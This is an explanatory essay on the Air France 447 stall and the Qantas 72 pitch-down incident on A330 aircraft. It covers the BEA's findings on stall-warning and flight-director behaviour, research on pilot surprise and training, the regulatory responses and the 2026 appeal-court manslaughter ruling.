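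The flying pilot may have feared an overspeed rather than a stall. He said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The BEA identifies several things that could have suggested an overspeed. These include the noise of the air and also the buffet, because pilots' training material linked buffet with excessive speed as well as with stalls. The central warning display also showed a maximum speed but no minimum. Finally, the sudden recovery of ADR 2 disturbed the arrow on the speed scale that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. Around the time of the stall warning, the arrow indicated that the aircraft was accelerating.

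The pilot flying made nose-down inputs from about 02:12:17, and the angle of attack decreased, but every valid reading for the rest of the flight was 35° or higher. The BEA considered that by about 02:12 only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

### What would have happened without any stick inputs?

The BEA simulated the flight from 02:10:00 to 02:10:54 to separate the pilot's effect from the weather's. It fed the recorded stick and thrust inputs into a computer model of the A330, then adjusted simulated gusts until the model's movements matched the recorded ones. The model is valid only for conditions that Airbus had explored in flight tests, so it could not simulate the stall.

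The gusts changed vertical acceleration by only about 0.2 g, and the pilot's inputs caused most of the remaining pitch movement. Without those inputs, the aircraft would have gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

This is expected under alternate 2 law, which still holds the flight path roughly steady when the stick is centred but does nothing to stop a roll.

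The result is strong evidence that the loss of airspeed data did not require a quick correction in pitch. Although the handover was sudden, only the roll needed prompt attention. A pilot could have kept the wings level with small movements and used most of the first minute to work out the fault.

The simulation does not show that the aircraft would have been safe for much longer without a pilot. The bank would probably have kept growing, and the thrust was too low for level flight. The BEA notes that in this law an A330 with too little thrust eventually stalls even if nobody touches the stick. As a rough estimate, if lift were 18 times drag and the engines produced 30% less thrust than the aircraft needed, its calibrated airspeed would fall by about 0.2 knots per second. The normal 40-knot margin to the stall warning would then last more than three minutes.

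The BEA's simulation also doesn't show that the autopilot should have stayed on. It modelled an aircraft with no pilot inputs, not one whose autopilot was reacting to false speeds. In December 2010, EASA told crews in this situation to wait until the speeds had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot, because of the risk of an uncontrolled pitch movement. But the simulation does weaken the case for handing all control to the pilots at once, since an automatic mode that needed no airspeed data and only kept the wings level would have dealt with most of what the aircraft faced in that first minute.

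### The flight director's return

The flight director bars disappeared at 02:10:08 and then came back six times, mostly with a climb as their target.

| Bars visible | Target in pitch |
|---|---|
| 02:10:17 to 02:10:21 | Return to the cruise altitude |
| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 02:10:42 to 02:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
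| 02:12:52 to 02:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 02:13:57 to 02:13:58 | Unknown |

The target of 6,000 feet per minute, copied from the aircraft's own rate of climb, appeared while ADR 1 and ADR 3 were both still giving wrong speeds. The guidance computers need two of the three ADRs, and any two include ADR 1 or ADR 3, so the computers must have accepted at least one wrong speed.

The flight director bars were then indicating more nose-up, while the monitoring pilot was asking for a descent. The flying pilot lowered the nose, so he was not simply following the bars, but he did not lower it enough to stop the climb.

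The flight director bars probably did more harm during their longest return, which began four seconds before the continuous stall warning and lasted 53 seconds. The bars were directing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. As the aircraft slowed and began to sink, the pilot could only pursue that climb by raising the nose further, which is the opposite of a stall recovery. The BEA estimates that the bars could have prompted him to hold the nose about 12.5° up. The stall warning procedure for take-off happened to specify the same angle, and he may have remembered it.

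Pilots normally follow the flight director, and bars that vanish and then return seem more trustworthy because their return implies that the data is good again. In the seconds after the stall warning began, the aircraft symbol on the display stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. The BEA concluded that the pilot had probably tried to follow the bar, but it could not be sure the crew had noticed the bars disappear and return.

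The title of AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) goes beyond this evidence. The recorder stored whether the flight director bars were visible but not their positions, which investigators had to reconstruct from incomplete data on ADR 2. The bars may well have encouraged the pilot to pull back, but they cannot account for his first pull, because he began it while they were still guiding him to the cruise altitude and continued it after they had disappeared.

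### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

False air data silenced the stall warning in two ways. In the first case, soon after the autopilot disconnected, the pull on the stick raised the angle of attack above the warning threshold. The warning sounded at 02:10:10 and 02:10:13, each time for less than a second. It should have continued until about 02:10:15.5 and sounded again from 02:10:17 to 02:10:19. According to the BEA, it was likely cut short because all three Mach values had become abnormally low, which raised the threshold to about 10°. The pilots therefore heard only fragments of a genuine warning and could easily have dismissed them as false.

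The second was the rule that invalidates the angle-of-attack readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The stall warning cannot sound without a valid reading.

During the stall, the measured speed was far below the real speed. The last recorded values were a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute, a ground speed of 107 knots and a nose-up pitch of 16.2°. If wind is ignored, the aircraft was moving at about 150 knots along a path 45° below the horizon, with an angle of attack of around 60°. Pitot probes cannot measure total pressure properly when air meets them at such an angle, so they read low even though they were no longer blocked.

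The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped just after the captain returned to the cockpit. It started again ten times before impact. It came on whenever the angle of attack fell enough for at least one reading to become valid, and stopped when the angle rose again and all the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots.

The BEA found that a clear nose-down input could bring the stall warning back. On at least two occasions, from 02:12:52 to 02:12:57 and from 02:13:52 to 02:14:02, the pilot flying appears to have responded to the returning warning by pulling the nose up. This increased the angle of attack, lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning. The BEA did not find that he reacted this way every time, or that he had learned to silence the warning by pulling up.

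The flight director bars may also have influenced those two inputs. They reappeared during both periods, and in the first they again indicated a climb. The recordings don't show whether the pilot was responding to the warning or to the bars.

### The dispute over the warning

The design of the stall warning became a public dispute in the summer of 2011, after the BEA published its third interim report. Air France complained that the "misleading stopping and starting" of the warning contradicted the true state of the aircraft, and sent its concerns to EASA on 1 August, FlightGlobal reported. The pilots' union SNPL said the alarm had sounded each time the crew reacted correctly and stopped each time they raised the nose.

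French newspapers then reported that the BEA had removed a recommendation about the stall warning from its draft days before publication. According to Claims Journal (2011), the BEA replied that the recommendation had been "premature" and that the matter needed more investigation. It said the recommendation concerned extreme angles of attack that flight tests never reach. The union suspected that the investigators were scapegoating the crew, and threatened to stop assisting them. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Jean-Paul Troadec, the BEA's director, later complained of "unjust accusation" against the investigation.

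The union was right about the mechanism, but the investigators established the pattern on at least two occasions, which does not support the union's "each time". The 60-knot rule also cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the stall warning stopped only after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, and by then the angle of attack was above 40°.

The rule did make the stall harder to diagnose from that point on. The captain probably heard the warning as he approached the cockpit, and it stopped within seconds of his arrival. The BEA agreed that the stops and starts may have made his analysis considerably more difficult, although it thought recovery was probably already impossible. The final report reinstated the subject in July 2012, recommending that EASA review how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

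### The BEA's account of the causes

The BEA describes the accident as a succession of events:

1. The measured airspeeds became inconsistent for a time, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate.
2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
3. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it.
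4. The monitoring pilot noticed the deviation late, and the flying pilot did not correct it enough.
5. The crew did not recognise the approaching stall or respond to it immediately, and the aircraft left its flight envelope.
6. The crew did not diagnose the stall, so they never made the inputs that could have ended it.

The only technical trigger was the first event, which was over within about a minute. The engines worked throughout the flight, and the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded. This supports the view of Troadec, who in The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* attributed the accident to a crew that took the aircraft outside its normal operating conditions without understanding the situation.

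The BEA attributes the other five events to more than human failure. According to its explanation, the aircraft did not clearly display the airspeed fault, the flight director was misleading, and no visual sign confirmed the stall warning. The BEA also cites gaps in the crew's training and weaknesses in how the industry learned from earlier incidents. The loss of airspeed data began the accident, and poor information from the aircraft helped to prolong it after the probes had recovered.

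### What the BEA asked for and how regulators responded

Several of the BEA's recommendations concerned the displays and warnings. In 2011 it asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly. The final report asked EASA to:

- review whether the flight director should return without action by the crew;
- make it disappear, or show appropriate orders, when the stall warning sounds;
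- study a dedicated warning to tell the crew when monitoring of this kind has been triggered;
- decide when a visual stall indication should be mandatory alongside the sound;
- review the conditions under which the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

The BEA also wanted flight recorders to store the position of the flight director bars and the flight data shown on the right-hand display, so that future investigators would not have to reconstruct them.

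EASA first concentrated on the probes. In 2009 it banned one Thales model from the A330 and A340 and allowed no more than one probe of a newer Thales model on each aircraft. In 2011 it proposed certification rules that covered ice crystals. On the day the final report was published, EASA welcomed the findings and cited this work, along with action on pilot training and a policy on how crews interact with automation.

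EASA and the BEA disagreed more about how serious the original fault was. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried multiple pitot blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. The BEA concluded that the assumptions about crew behaviour behind that rating had not held on Air France 447, and that confirming the rating would take more evidence from airline operations. The BEA has the better argument, because a simulator session with test pilots can show that the aircraft is controllable, but it is weak evidence of how an airline crew will react when the same failure surprises them at night.

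## How well do pilots take over when automation hands them unreliable data?

Air France 447 was one of more than 30 flights on which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. None of the others crashed. Their pilots did not expect the failure either, so these flights are the best evidence of how airline crews respond when the autopilot disconnects and the instruments disagree.

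### Thirteen similar failures

The BEA examined 13 of them in detail: four from Air France, four from Qatar Airways, two each from TAM and Air Caraïbes Atlantique, and one from Northwest. It chose flights for which it had the crew's report, the recorded flight data and the aircraft's own list of faults, and left out others for lack of information. Its *Interim Report n°2* states that these gaps do not undermine the analysis.

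That is plausible for the computers, which follow fixed rules, but less so for the crews. One foreign airline searched the data that its A330s had recorded since June 2006 and found 14 events, only four of which its crews had reported. A study that includes only events reported by crews therefore tends to miss flights on which the pilots noticed little or didn't think the event was worth mentioning.

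All 13 failures happened in cloud and turbulence, between 34,000 and 39,000 feet. The longest continuous false reading lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the captain's display on Air France 447, so the other crews' better outcomes were not simply due to shorter failures.

Airbus expected pilots in this situation to begin with memory items, a few actions that they perform from memory before opening a checklist.

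| What happened | Flights out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight | 12 |
| The stall warning sounded | At least 9 |
| The crew deliberately descended after a stall warning | 5 |
| The crew did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed | 4 |
| The crew appears to have applied the memory items | 0 |
| The aircraft left its flight envelope | 0 |

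The evidence that crews did not carry out the memory items is indirect but fairly strong. The flight directors came back on every flight, so nobody seems to have switched them off. Thrust lock stayed active for long periods, so nobody quickly disconnected the autothrust and set the thrust by hand. No crew tried to set the 5° nose-up attitude that the procedure called for at that altitude.

The crews concentrated on flying instead. They held roughly the cruise attitude or descended to gain some margin. Apart from the deliberate descents, one of which was 3,500 feet, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. Two of the four crews that misread the situation blamed the angle-of-attack sensors. The other two correctly decided that the speeds were "erroneous" but did not connect that with the procedure for "unreliable" speeds.

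There were at least nine stall warnings, and possibly more, because the recorders did not always store them. Turbulence explains most of them, since the margin to the warning is so small in cruise, and only one followed a distinct control input. The warnings were genuine, but so brief that a pilot could mistake them for another false indication.

### What other crews reported

The BEA also compared the statements of crews from 17 similar events, only two of which were among the 13. These pilots found the situation hard to analyse and rarely called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Some faced so many warnings that they did not know which procedure to choose. Many noticed the stall warning, were surprised by it and tended to regard it as inconsistent with everything else.

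Others rejected the procedure because of its name. They were sure the speeds were wrong, so they did not think of them as "unreliable" and saw no use in the procedure.

The event most like Air France 447 belongs to neither group and occurred on 12 November 2003, when ice blocked at least two pitot probes on a TAM A330-200 at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose by 8°. Nose-up inputs like these set off the stall warning several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard.

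This went on for four minutes. The load factor ranged from 1.96 g to −0.26 g, low enough that loose objects in the cabin would have risen to the ceiling. The nose reached 13° up and the angle of attack reached 10°, yet the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The BEA left the flight out of its main study because it had no report from the crew.

The BEA's human factors group asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded as the crew of Air France 447 did. Judging by these flights, most crews would also have failed to use the procedure, and at least one crew had pulled back abruptly when the autopilot disconnected, before Air France 447. But the TAM pilots pushed forward when the stall warning sounded, and no crew in the other recorded cases kept pulling back through a continuous warning until the aircraft stalled.

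### Survival is not proof that the handover worked

Airbus's safety case relied on crews recognising the failure and applying a procedure. The 13 crews all survived, but none applied the procedure and four did not fully recognise the failure. Their flights therefore provide little evidence about whether the planned response works.

They probably came through safely because the A330 needs very little from its pilots in the first minute, as the BEA's simulation of Air France 447 without stick inputs showed. A crew that keeps the wings level and does little else is responding almost correctly, whether or not it knows what has failed.

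Airbus could fairly argue that these were still successful handovers, because EASA assumes that crews have basic handling skills as well as a procedure, and those skills were enough in all 13 cases. But the safety case then depends on handling skill alone when the pilots are most surprised, and the TAM flight shows how small the safety margin can be.

Thirteen safe flights are also a small sample. If crews lost control in one event out of ten, a run of 13 without an accident would still occur about a quarter of the time.

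Crews would have to meet a much higher standard. Suppose the failure happens at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the conventional limit for a "major" failure. To keep the resulting crashes below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, crews could lose control in no more than one in 10,000 events. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 consecutive safe outcomes. The known record has one crash in 30-odd events. If other airlines' crews reported as few events as the foreign airline's crews did, the real figure might be closer to one in 100. One crash is too few to establish a rate, but both figures are far higher than one in 10,000.

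### The unreliable airspeed procedure

The procedure works because a particular pitch attitude and thrust setting produce a predictable speed for a given weight, altitude, and flap and landing gear position. Pilots can therefore fly safely without an airspeed reading by controlling pitch and thrust. The attitude display still works because it does not depend on the pitot probes.

On the A330 the crew should do the following:

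1. If the false speed endangers the flight, turn off the autopilot, flight directors and autothrust, and set a pitch and thrust from memory. The values are 15° nose-up with take-off thrust just after take-off, 10° with climb thrust below 10,000 feet, and 5° with climb thrust above that. Leave the flaps as they are and retract the speedbrakes and landing gear.
2. When the flight path is stable, look up the more exact pitch and thrust for level flight in the handbook's tables.
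3. Work out which air data references are wrong.

The memorized pitch and thrust values are only meant for temporary use. Air France 447 was flying level with its nose about 1.8° up, so a pilot who sets 5° of pitch and climb thrust in cruise starts a climb and has to move on to the tables fairly soon.

The condition at the start of step 1 caused trouble because an aircraft in level cruise with an experienced pilot at the controls may not seem to be in danger, so a crew can reasonably skip the memory items. This did not matter much in the Airbus version, where the next part of the procedure still included a check that the automatic systems were off. Air France had split the procedure in two, and the second part did not repeat this check for crews who had skipped the first. Its pilots could therefore follow the written steps correctly and still leave the flight directors on, which could then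 reappear with misleading orders.

A crew has to recognise that the data is unreliable before it can apply the memory items. The BEA argues that these work only as reflexes, which pilots link directly to the anomaly without having to reason. That requires a clear signal, enough practice and no other indications that suggest a different action. On the A330, the most prominent alerts concerned the autopilot and the control law, and the flight directors could prompt the pilots to do something else.

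### What pilots had practised before 2009

All three pilots on Air France 447 had trained for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, both co-pilots within the previous six months, but the exercise had little in common with what happened over the Atlantic.

| | Air France's exercise in 2008–09 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Control law | Normal | Alternate 2B |
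| Airspeeds | All three wrong in a similar way | Three speeds failing at different times |
| Alarms | None | Autopilot disconnection, stall warning and a series of messages |
| Surprise | Little or none, according to the airline's pilots | Complete |

In the simulator, the pilots had to notice that the speed did not match their pitch and thrust, but in the real failure they had to pick out the same problem from a stream of alerts about its consequences. The simulator briefing booklet had also told them that, except in special circumstances, the A330's computers would reject the false speeds and the central display would show the fault.

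The booklet listed the stall warning among the things that could help a crew with unreliable speeds, but a 2004 Airbus bulletin on the same failure mentioned an "undue stall warning" as a possible symptom. Pilots therefore had reason to trust or doubt the warning, depending on which of their documents they remembered.

Stall training had similar gaps. Pilots practised the approach to a stall at low altitude when they qualified on the smaller A320, and Air France did not repeat the exercise when pilots moved to the A330 or in recurrent training. Simulators could not reproduce a full stall for lack of flight-test data. Airbus wrote in its training manual that training in recovery from unusual attitudes was superfluous because of the protections of normal law.

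Airbus knew that surprise was a problem. In 2008 it gave airlines a presentation on unreliable airspeed that covered startle, the risk of stalling at high altitude, and confusion between low-speed and high-speed buffet. All three were relevant to the crash of Air France 447 a year later.

### Experiments on surprise

The effect of surprise is difficult to study in accidents because there is no comparison flight in which the crew expected the failure. In a simulator, researchers can give pilots the same failure with and without advance notice.

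Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots faced a stall, windshear and an engine failure on take-off, all of which airline pilots routinely practise. They responded appropriately and similarly when the events came in the familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the events were unexpected. The researchers suggest that routine training may teach pilots to respond to the exercise more than to the failure.

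In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from two simulated stalls after some practice, one expected and one unexpected. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following parts of the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Because each pilot flew both versions, differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the result.

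In other work, Landman and her colleagues distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a brief physical reaction to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise arises when events do not fit a person's understanding of the situation, and it can last until they find an explanation that fits. On this account, a crew can get over the startle in seconds but remain confused for minutes, particularly if the indications keep changing.

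The BEA cites research on alarms in which people under heavy workload ignored sounds, especially rare or unreliable ones, and gave more weight to what they saw when sight and hearing conflicted. These tendencies plausibly explain why none of the pilots on Air France 447 mentioned a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds, although nobody can test this explanation on that crew.

These experiments are small, and neither of the two simulator studies involved a loss of airspeed. Pilots in a simulator know that their lives are not at risk and that something unusual will probably happen, so the tests may well understate the effect. I would not use them to estimate how often crews fail, but they weaken the assumption that a pilot who performs well in a scheduled exercise will do as well in cruise at night.

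### The assumption in safety assessments

In safety assessments, manufacturers often assume that the crew will respond to a failure correctly and in time. This assumption can lower the failure's severity class and therefore the level of reliability that the regulator requires.

The "major" rating for airspeed loss on the A330 relied on this kind of credit. EASA generally assumed that pilots had received the training they needed to apply the flight manual's procedures, but it did not examine the exercises that individual airlines ran. In 2004, a joint evaluation of A330 training by the European authorities found no need for specific training related to failure conditions.

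EASA tested procedures in a simulator, where its pilots deliberately performed the steps imprecisely to see how much error a procedure could tolerate. This is useful for checking a procedure once a crew has correctly chosen it, but it does not test whether an airline crew would choose it. Most of the crews in the BEA's two groups did not choose the right procedure.

The major rating also meant that Airbus did not have to report individual events to EASA. After the French authority handed over the A330 files in November 2005, with one case from 2003, EASA heard of no further cases on the A330 or A340 until September 2008, when it learned of them because the head of Air Caraïbes had written to the French authority about two of his own flights. In-service events could have shown that crews were not responding as expected, but the assumption that they would had helped keep EASA from learning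 of those events.

### The NTSB's criticism and what regulators changed

After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the same kind of assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, published in September 2019.

The NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS, the function that moved the stabiliser nose-down. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that came with that failure. The crews on the accident flights had to deal with the stabiliser movement and these warnings together, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

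The objection also applies to the A330. Assessors who treat a failure as a single event with a single symptom will underestimate the time pilots need, because much of the work is finding the one cause behind several alerts.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX for the combined effect of all the alerts, to extend the review to other airliners, and to develop proper methods for validating assumptions about pilots. It also asked for standards for diagnostic tools that help crews see which failure to deal with first.

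In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. After two years, the act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners unless their alerting systems ranked alerts by urgency and helped the crew prioritise its actions. Congress later exempted the 737 MAX versions already going through certification, provided Boeing made other safety changes.

Europe had by then dealt with part of the training problem. Since 2014, manufacturers have had to submit data on the minimum pilot training for each new aircraft type. EASA approves the data, and training organisations must follow it. These reforms still leave the harder task of measuring, before an aircraft enters service, how a surprised crew behaves.

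### Training since 2009

Regulators and manufacturers have changed what pilots practise. In 2010, the main manufacturers agreed on a new stall recovery procedure that puts reducing the angle of attack ahead of adding thrust. Pilots had previously learned to do both at once and to lose as little altitude as possible, which could discourage them from lowering the nose far enough.

In 2013, the FAA adopted a rule requiring US airlines, from March 2019, to train pilots in manual flight without reliable airspeed and in recovery from full stalls and upsets. It separately tightened the standards for simulators used in this training so that they represent a full stall more realistically. EASA made upset prevention and recovery part of airline training in 2016 and extended it to new commercial pilots in December 2019.

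The evidence that any of this prevents accidents is limited. The best support comes from another experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018), *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Two groups of ten pilots practised handling an aircraft with controllability problems. One group's exercises were predictable, and the other's were varied and unannounced. In a surprise test, the second group was better at applying what it had learned. This suggests that the old unreliable airspeed session, with its fixed scenario and expected answer, taught pilots less than a varied, unannounced session of the same length could have.

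Airlines find it hard to surprise pilots in training. Managers at Airbus and Air France told the BEA that startle is difficult to create in a simulator and that trainees soon get to know the scenarios. To grade pilots fairly, an airline also has to give them all a similar syllabus, which makes it harder to surprise them.

Accident statistics are not enough to answer the question either. The events are rare, and airlines replaced the most vulnerable probes in the same years as they changed their training, so it would be unclear which change had caused any fall in serious incidents.

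### Who was responsible for Air France 447?

French courts have disagreed about whether the weaknesses in training and follow-up amounted to a crime. In 2023 the Paris criminal court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the court found imprudence and negligence, but ruled that no certain causal link with the crash could be proved. It did hold the companies civilly liable.

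The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal but then appealed against it. Keystone-ATS's *Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel pour le crash du Rio-Paris* reports that they called for convictions at the end of a second trial in autumn 2025.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The ruling held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

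The two courts differed mainly over causation. According to AFP's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, the appeal court held that a contributing fault can be enough for guilt even if it is not the only cause of an accident. In its view, the companies' faults had accumulated until an accident became possible, but the lower court had looked at them in isolation and ignored the chain of events in which the pilots acted.

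The court found four instances of negligence by Airbus. The two concerning the probes were that Airbus had underestimated how serious the failures were and had not properly informed the airlines. The judges noted that Airbus knew of 20 high-altitude icing incidents by the day of the crash. This is consistent with the BEA's figures, in which Airbus later counted 32 events up to 1 June 2009 but learned of 12 of them only after that date.

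In September 2007, Airbus recommended a newer Thales probe in a service bulletin and told airlines that it performed better in severe icing. Airbus dropped that claim when it revised the bulletin in November 2008. Three months later, Thales compared the newer probe with the older one in the laboratory, and the newer one did better in the icing conditions tested.

The court found that Air France had not given its pilots relevant training for several simultaneous failures and had made too little use of reports from crews who had been through similar incidents. It concluded that the two companies' inaction had left the crew without the means to understand what was happening. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the pilots had tried everything to get out of the situation.

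The companies deny any criminal fault. At the trial, Airbus's representative argued that human factors had been decisive, and after the verdict its lawyer said the decision had nothing to do with justice, law or safety. Air France said it regretted the conviction and pointed out that courts had previously dismissed its criminal liability, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). The French pilots' union was satisfied, and said blaming the outcome on the pilots alone would be unacceptable.

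The technical record supports much of the appeal court's reasoning. Other crews also had difficulty recognising the failure, the training did not resemble it, and the reporting system passed on too little about those crews' experiences. The record gives less support to the phrase "solely and entirely" if it refers to physical causes as well as legal responsibility. The pilots' inputs stalled an aircraft that was still controllable, and the recordings contain no sustained attempt to lower the nose.

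There was also a reasonable argument for the acquittal. Nobody can show that better training would have saved this particular crew, and the experiments on surprise suggest that even trained pilots sometimes fail. A court that demands certainty about the outcome will therefore find it hard to convict. The appeal court asked instead whether the companies' faults had helped create the situation, which is much easier to prove.

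Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* contrasts the ruling with a crash investigation that focused mainly on the pilots. The two differ less than this suggests, because the BEA, which ran the investigation, also criticised the training, the displays and the handling of earlier incidents. BEA investigations are not meant to assign blame, so the agency did not have to decide whose failure mattered most.

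Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which rules on points of law and does not rehear the evidence. Lawyers told Reuters the process could take years. If the court finds fault with the verdict, it could order another full trial.

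## How did one faulty unit of three make Qantas 72 pitch down?

Ice disrupted all three airspeed channels on Air France 447, so for a time the computers had no reliable majority to follow. On Qantas 72, only one of the three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) sent false values, and the other two worked normally throughout the flight. The aircraft still pitched down twice because the rule its flight control computers used to filter out bad angle-of-attack readings let some through.

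The A330 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs the failure from flight recorder data and Airbus simulations.

### Two dives in three minutes

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | ADIRU 1 starts sending false values in cruise at 37,000 feet |
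| 04:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 04:40:34 | The flight recorder captures the first false angle of attack, 50.6° |
| 04:41:12 | The crew engage the other autopilot, which stays on for 16 seconds |
| 04:42:27 | First dive |
| 04:45:08 | Second dive |
| 05:32:08 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The autopilot disconnected because the ADIRUs disagreed. It was off during both dives, so the nose-down commands came from the flight control computers themselves.

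In the two minutes before the first dive, the cockpit voice recorder picked up at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The aircraft was neither stalling nor flying too fast. Each stall or overspeed warning stopped almost at once, because the false values came in brief spikes, after which the reading returned to normal.

The crew received an early message that the inertial half of ADIRU 1 had failed. The air data half was sending the false angles, but no message about it appeared until 05:13, about half an hour after the first dive.

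In the first dive, the elevators moved to 10.3° nose-down within about a second. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon and the load factor fell to −0.80 g, so anyone without a seat belt accelerated towards the ceiling almost as fast as a dropped object falls. The captain pulled back on the stick within a second, but at first the elevators did not respond. The aircraft lost 650 feet. In the second, gentler dive, the load factor fell to +0.20 g and the aircraft lost about 400 feet.

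At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened when the first dive began. According to the ATSB, injuries were much more common and more severe among people who were unbelted or out of their seats.

### How the computers chose an angle of attack

The A330's flight control computers (PRIMs) start from the median of the three airspeed readings. They did not use the median for angle of attack, because of where those sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount. The median is then one of the wrong readings, and the computers may reject sensor 1 even if it is the most accurate.

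The PRIMs therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side. The logic, somewhat simplified, was:

1. Compare each reading with the median of all three, 25 times a second.
2. If the readings are consistent, use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how quickly that average can change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 departs too far from the median, ignore both and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
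4. If the departure continues for more than one second, reject that sensor's ADR for the rest of the flight. When the hold ends, use the average of sensor 3 and the remaining sensor.
5. If there has been no rejection when the hold ends, take a new average of sensors 1 and 2 and return to normal operation.

This worked well for most faults. If a sensor jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the PRIMs rejected it after one second, before the hold ended. A single short spike ended during the hold and had no effect, and neither did any further spikes within the same 1.2 seconds.

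The flaw was in the last step, where the PRIMs accepted the new average without checking the two readings against the median or limiting how far the result could jump.

### Why a spike 1.2 seconds later got through

Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with two spikes from sensor 1. The timeline below uses the values from that simulation, but the length of the first spike is only an example.

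| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle used by the PRIMs | What the PRIMs do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Average the two sensors |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Detect the spike and hold the last good value |
| 0.2 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Keep holding; the spike was too short for a rejection |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | End the hold and accept the new average |
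| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Continue to use the false average |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° | Limit how quickly the value can change |

The limit on the rate of change, which was meant to soften sudden jumps, prolonged the nose-down command. The false value passed through at the one moment when the limit did not apply, and the limit then slowed the return to the correct value. The false reading lasted only about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

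With readings of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3°, the median would have stayed at 2.3°. The two correct readings were therefore enough to prevent the dive, although using a simple median would have brought back the problem with sideways flight.

The two-spike sequence is a reconstruction. ADIRU 1 transmitted angle of attack 16 times a second, but the flight recorder stored it only once a second, so investigators could not see the exact timing of the spikes. The explanation of the first dive is still convincing, because the recorder captured a value of 50.6° immediately before each dive and the simulation matched the elevator movement. Simulating the second dive required a more complicated sequence of at least four spikes and two holds. One of those spikes was 16.9°, a value the recorder captured only later in the flight, so the details of the second dive are less certain.

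When a sensor produces many spikes, at least one hold is fairly likely to end during another spike. In the 12 minutes after the first spike, 29 of roughly 720 recorded samples were 50.6°, which suggests that sensor 1 was wrong about 4% of the time. If the spikes came at random, about one hold in 25 would have ended during another spike. On a flight with just one or two spikes, the risk would be tiny.

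### From a false angle to a dive

The wing was at about 2°, but the PRIMs were now using 26°, an angle at which the aircraft would be deep in a stall. Two functions responded by moving the elevators:

- High angle-of-attack protection could add up to about 4° of nose-down elevator in those conditions.
- Anti pitch-up compensation could add another 6°. It counters the tendency of a swept-wing aircraft to raise its nose further when the wing tips begin to stall at high speed.

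Together they account for the 10° of elevator in the first dive. While they were active, the stick did not affect the aircraft's pitch. According to Airbus, this lasted about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second.

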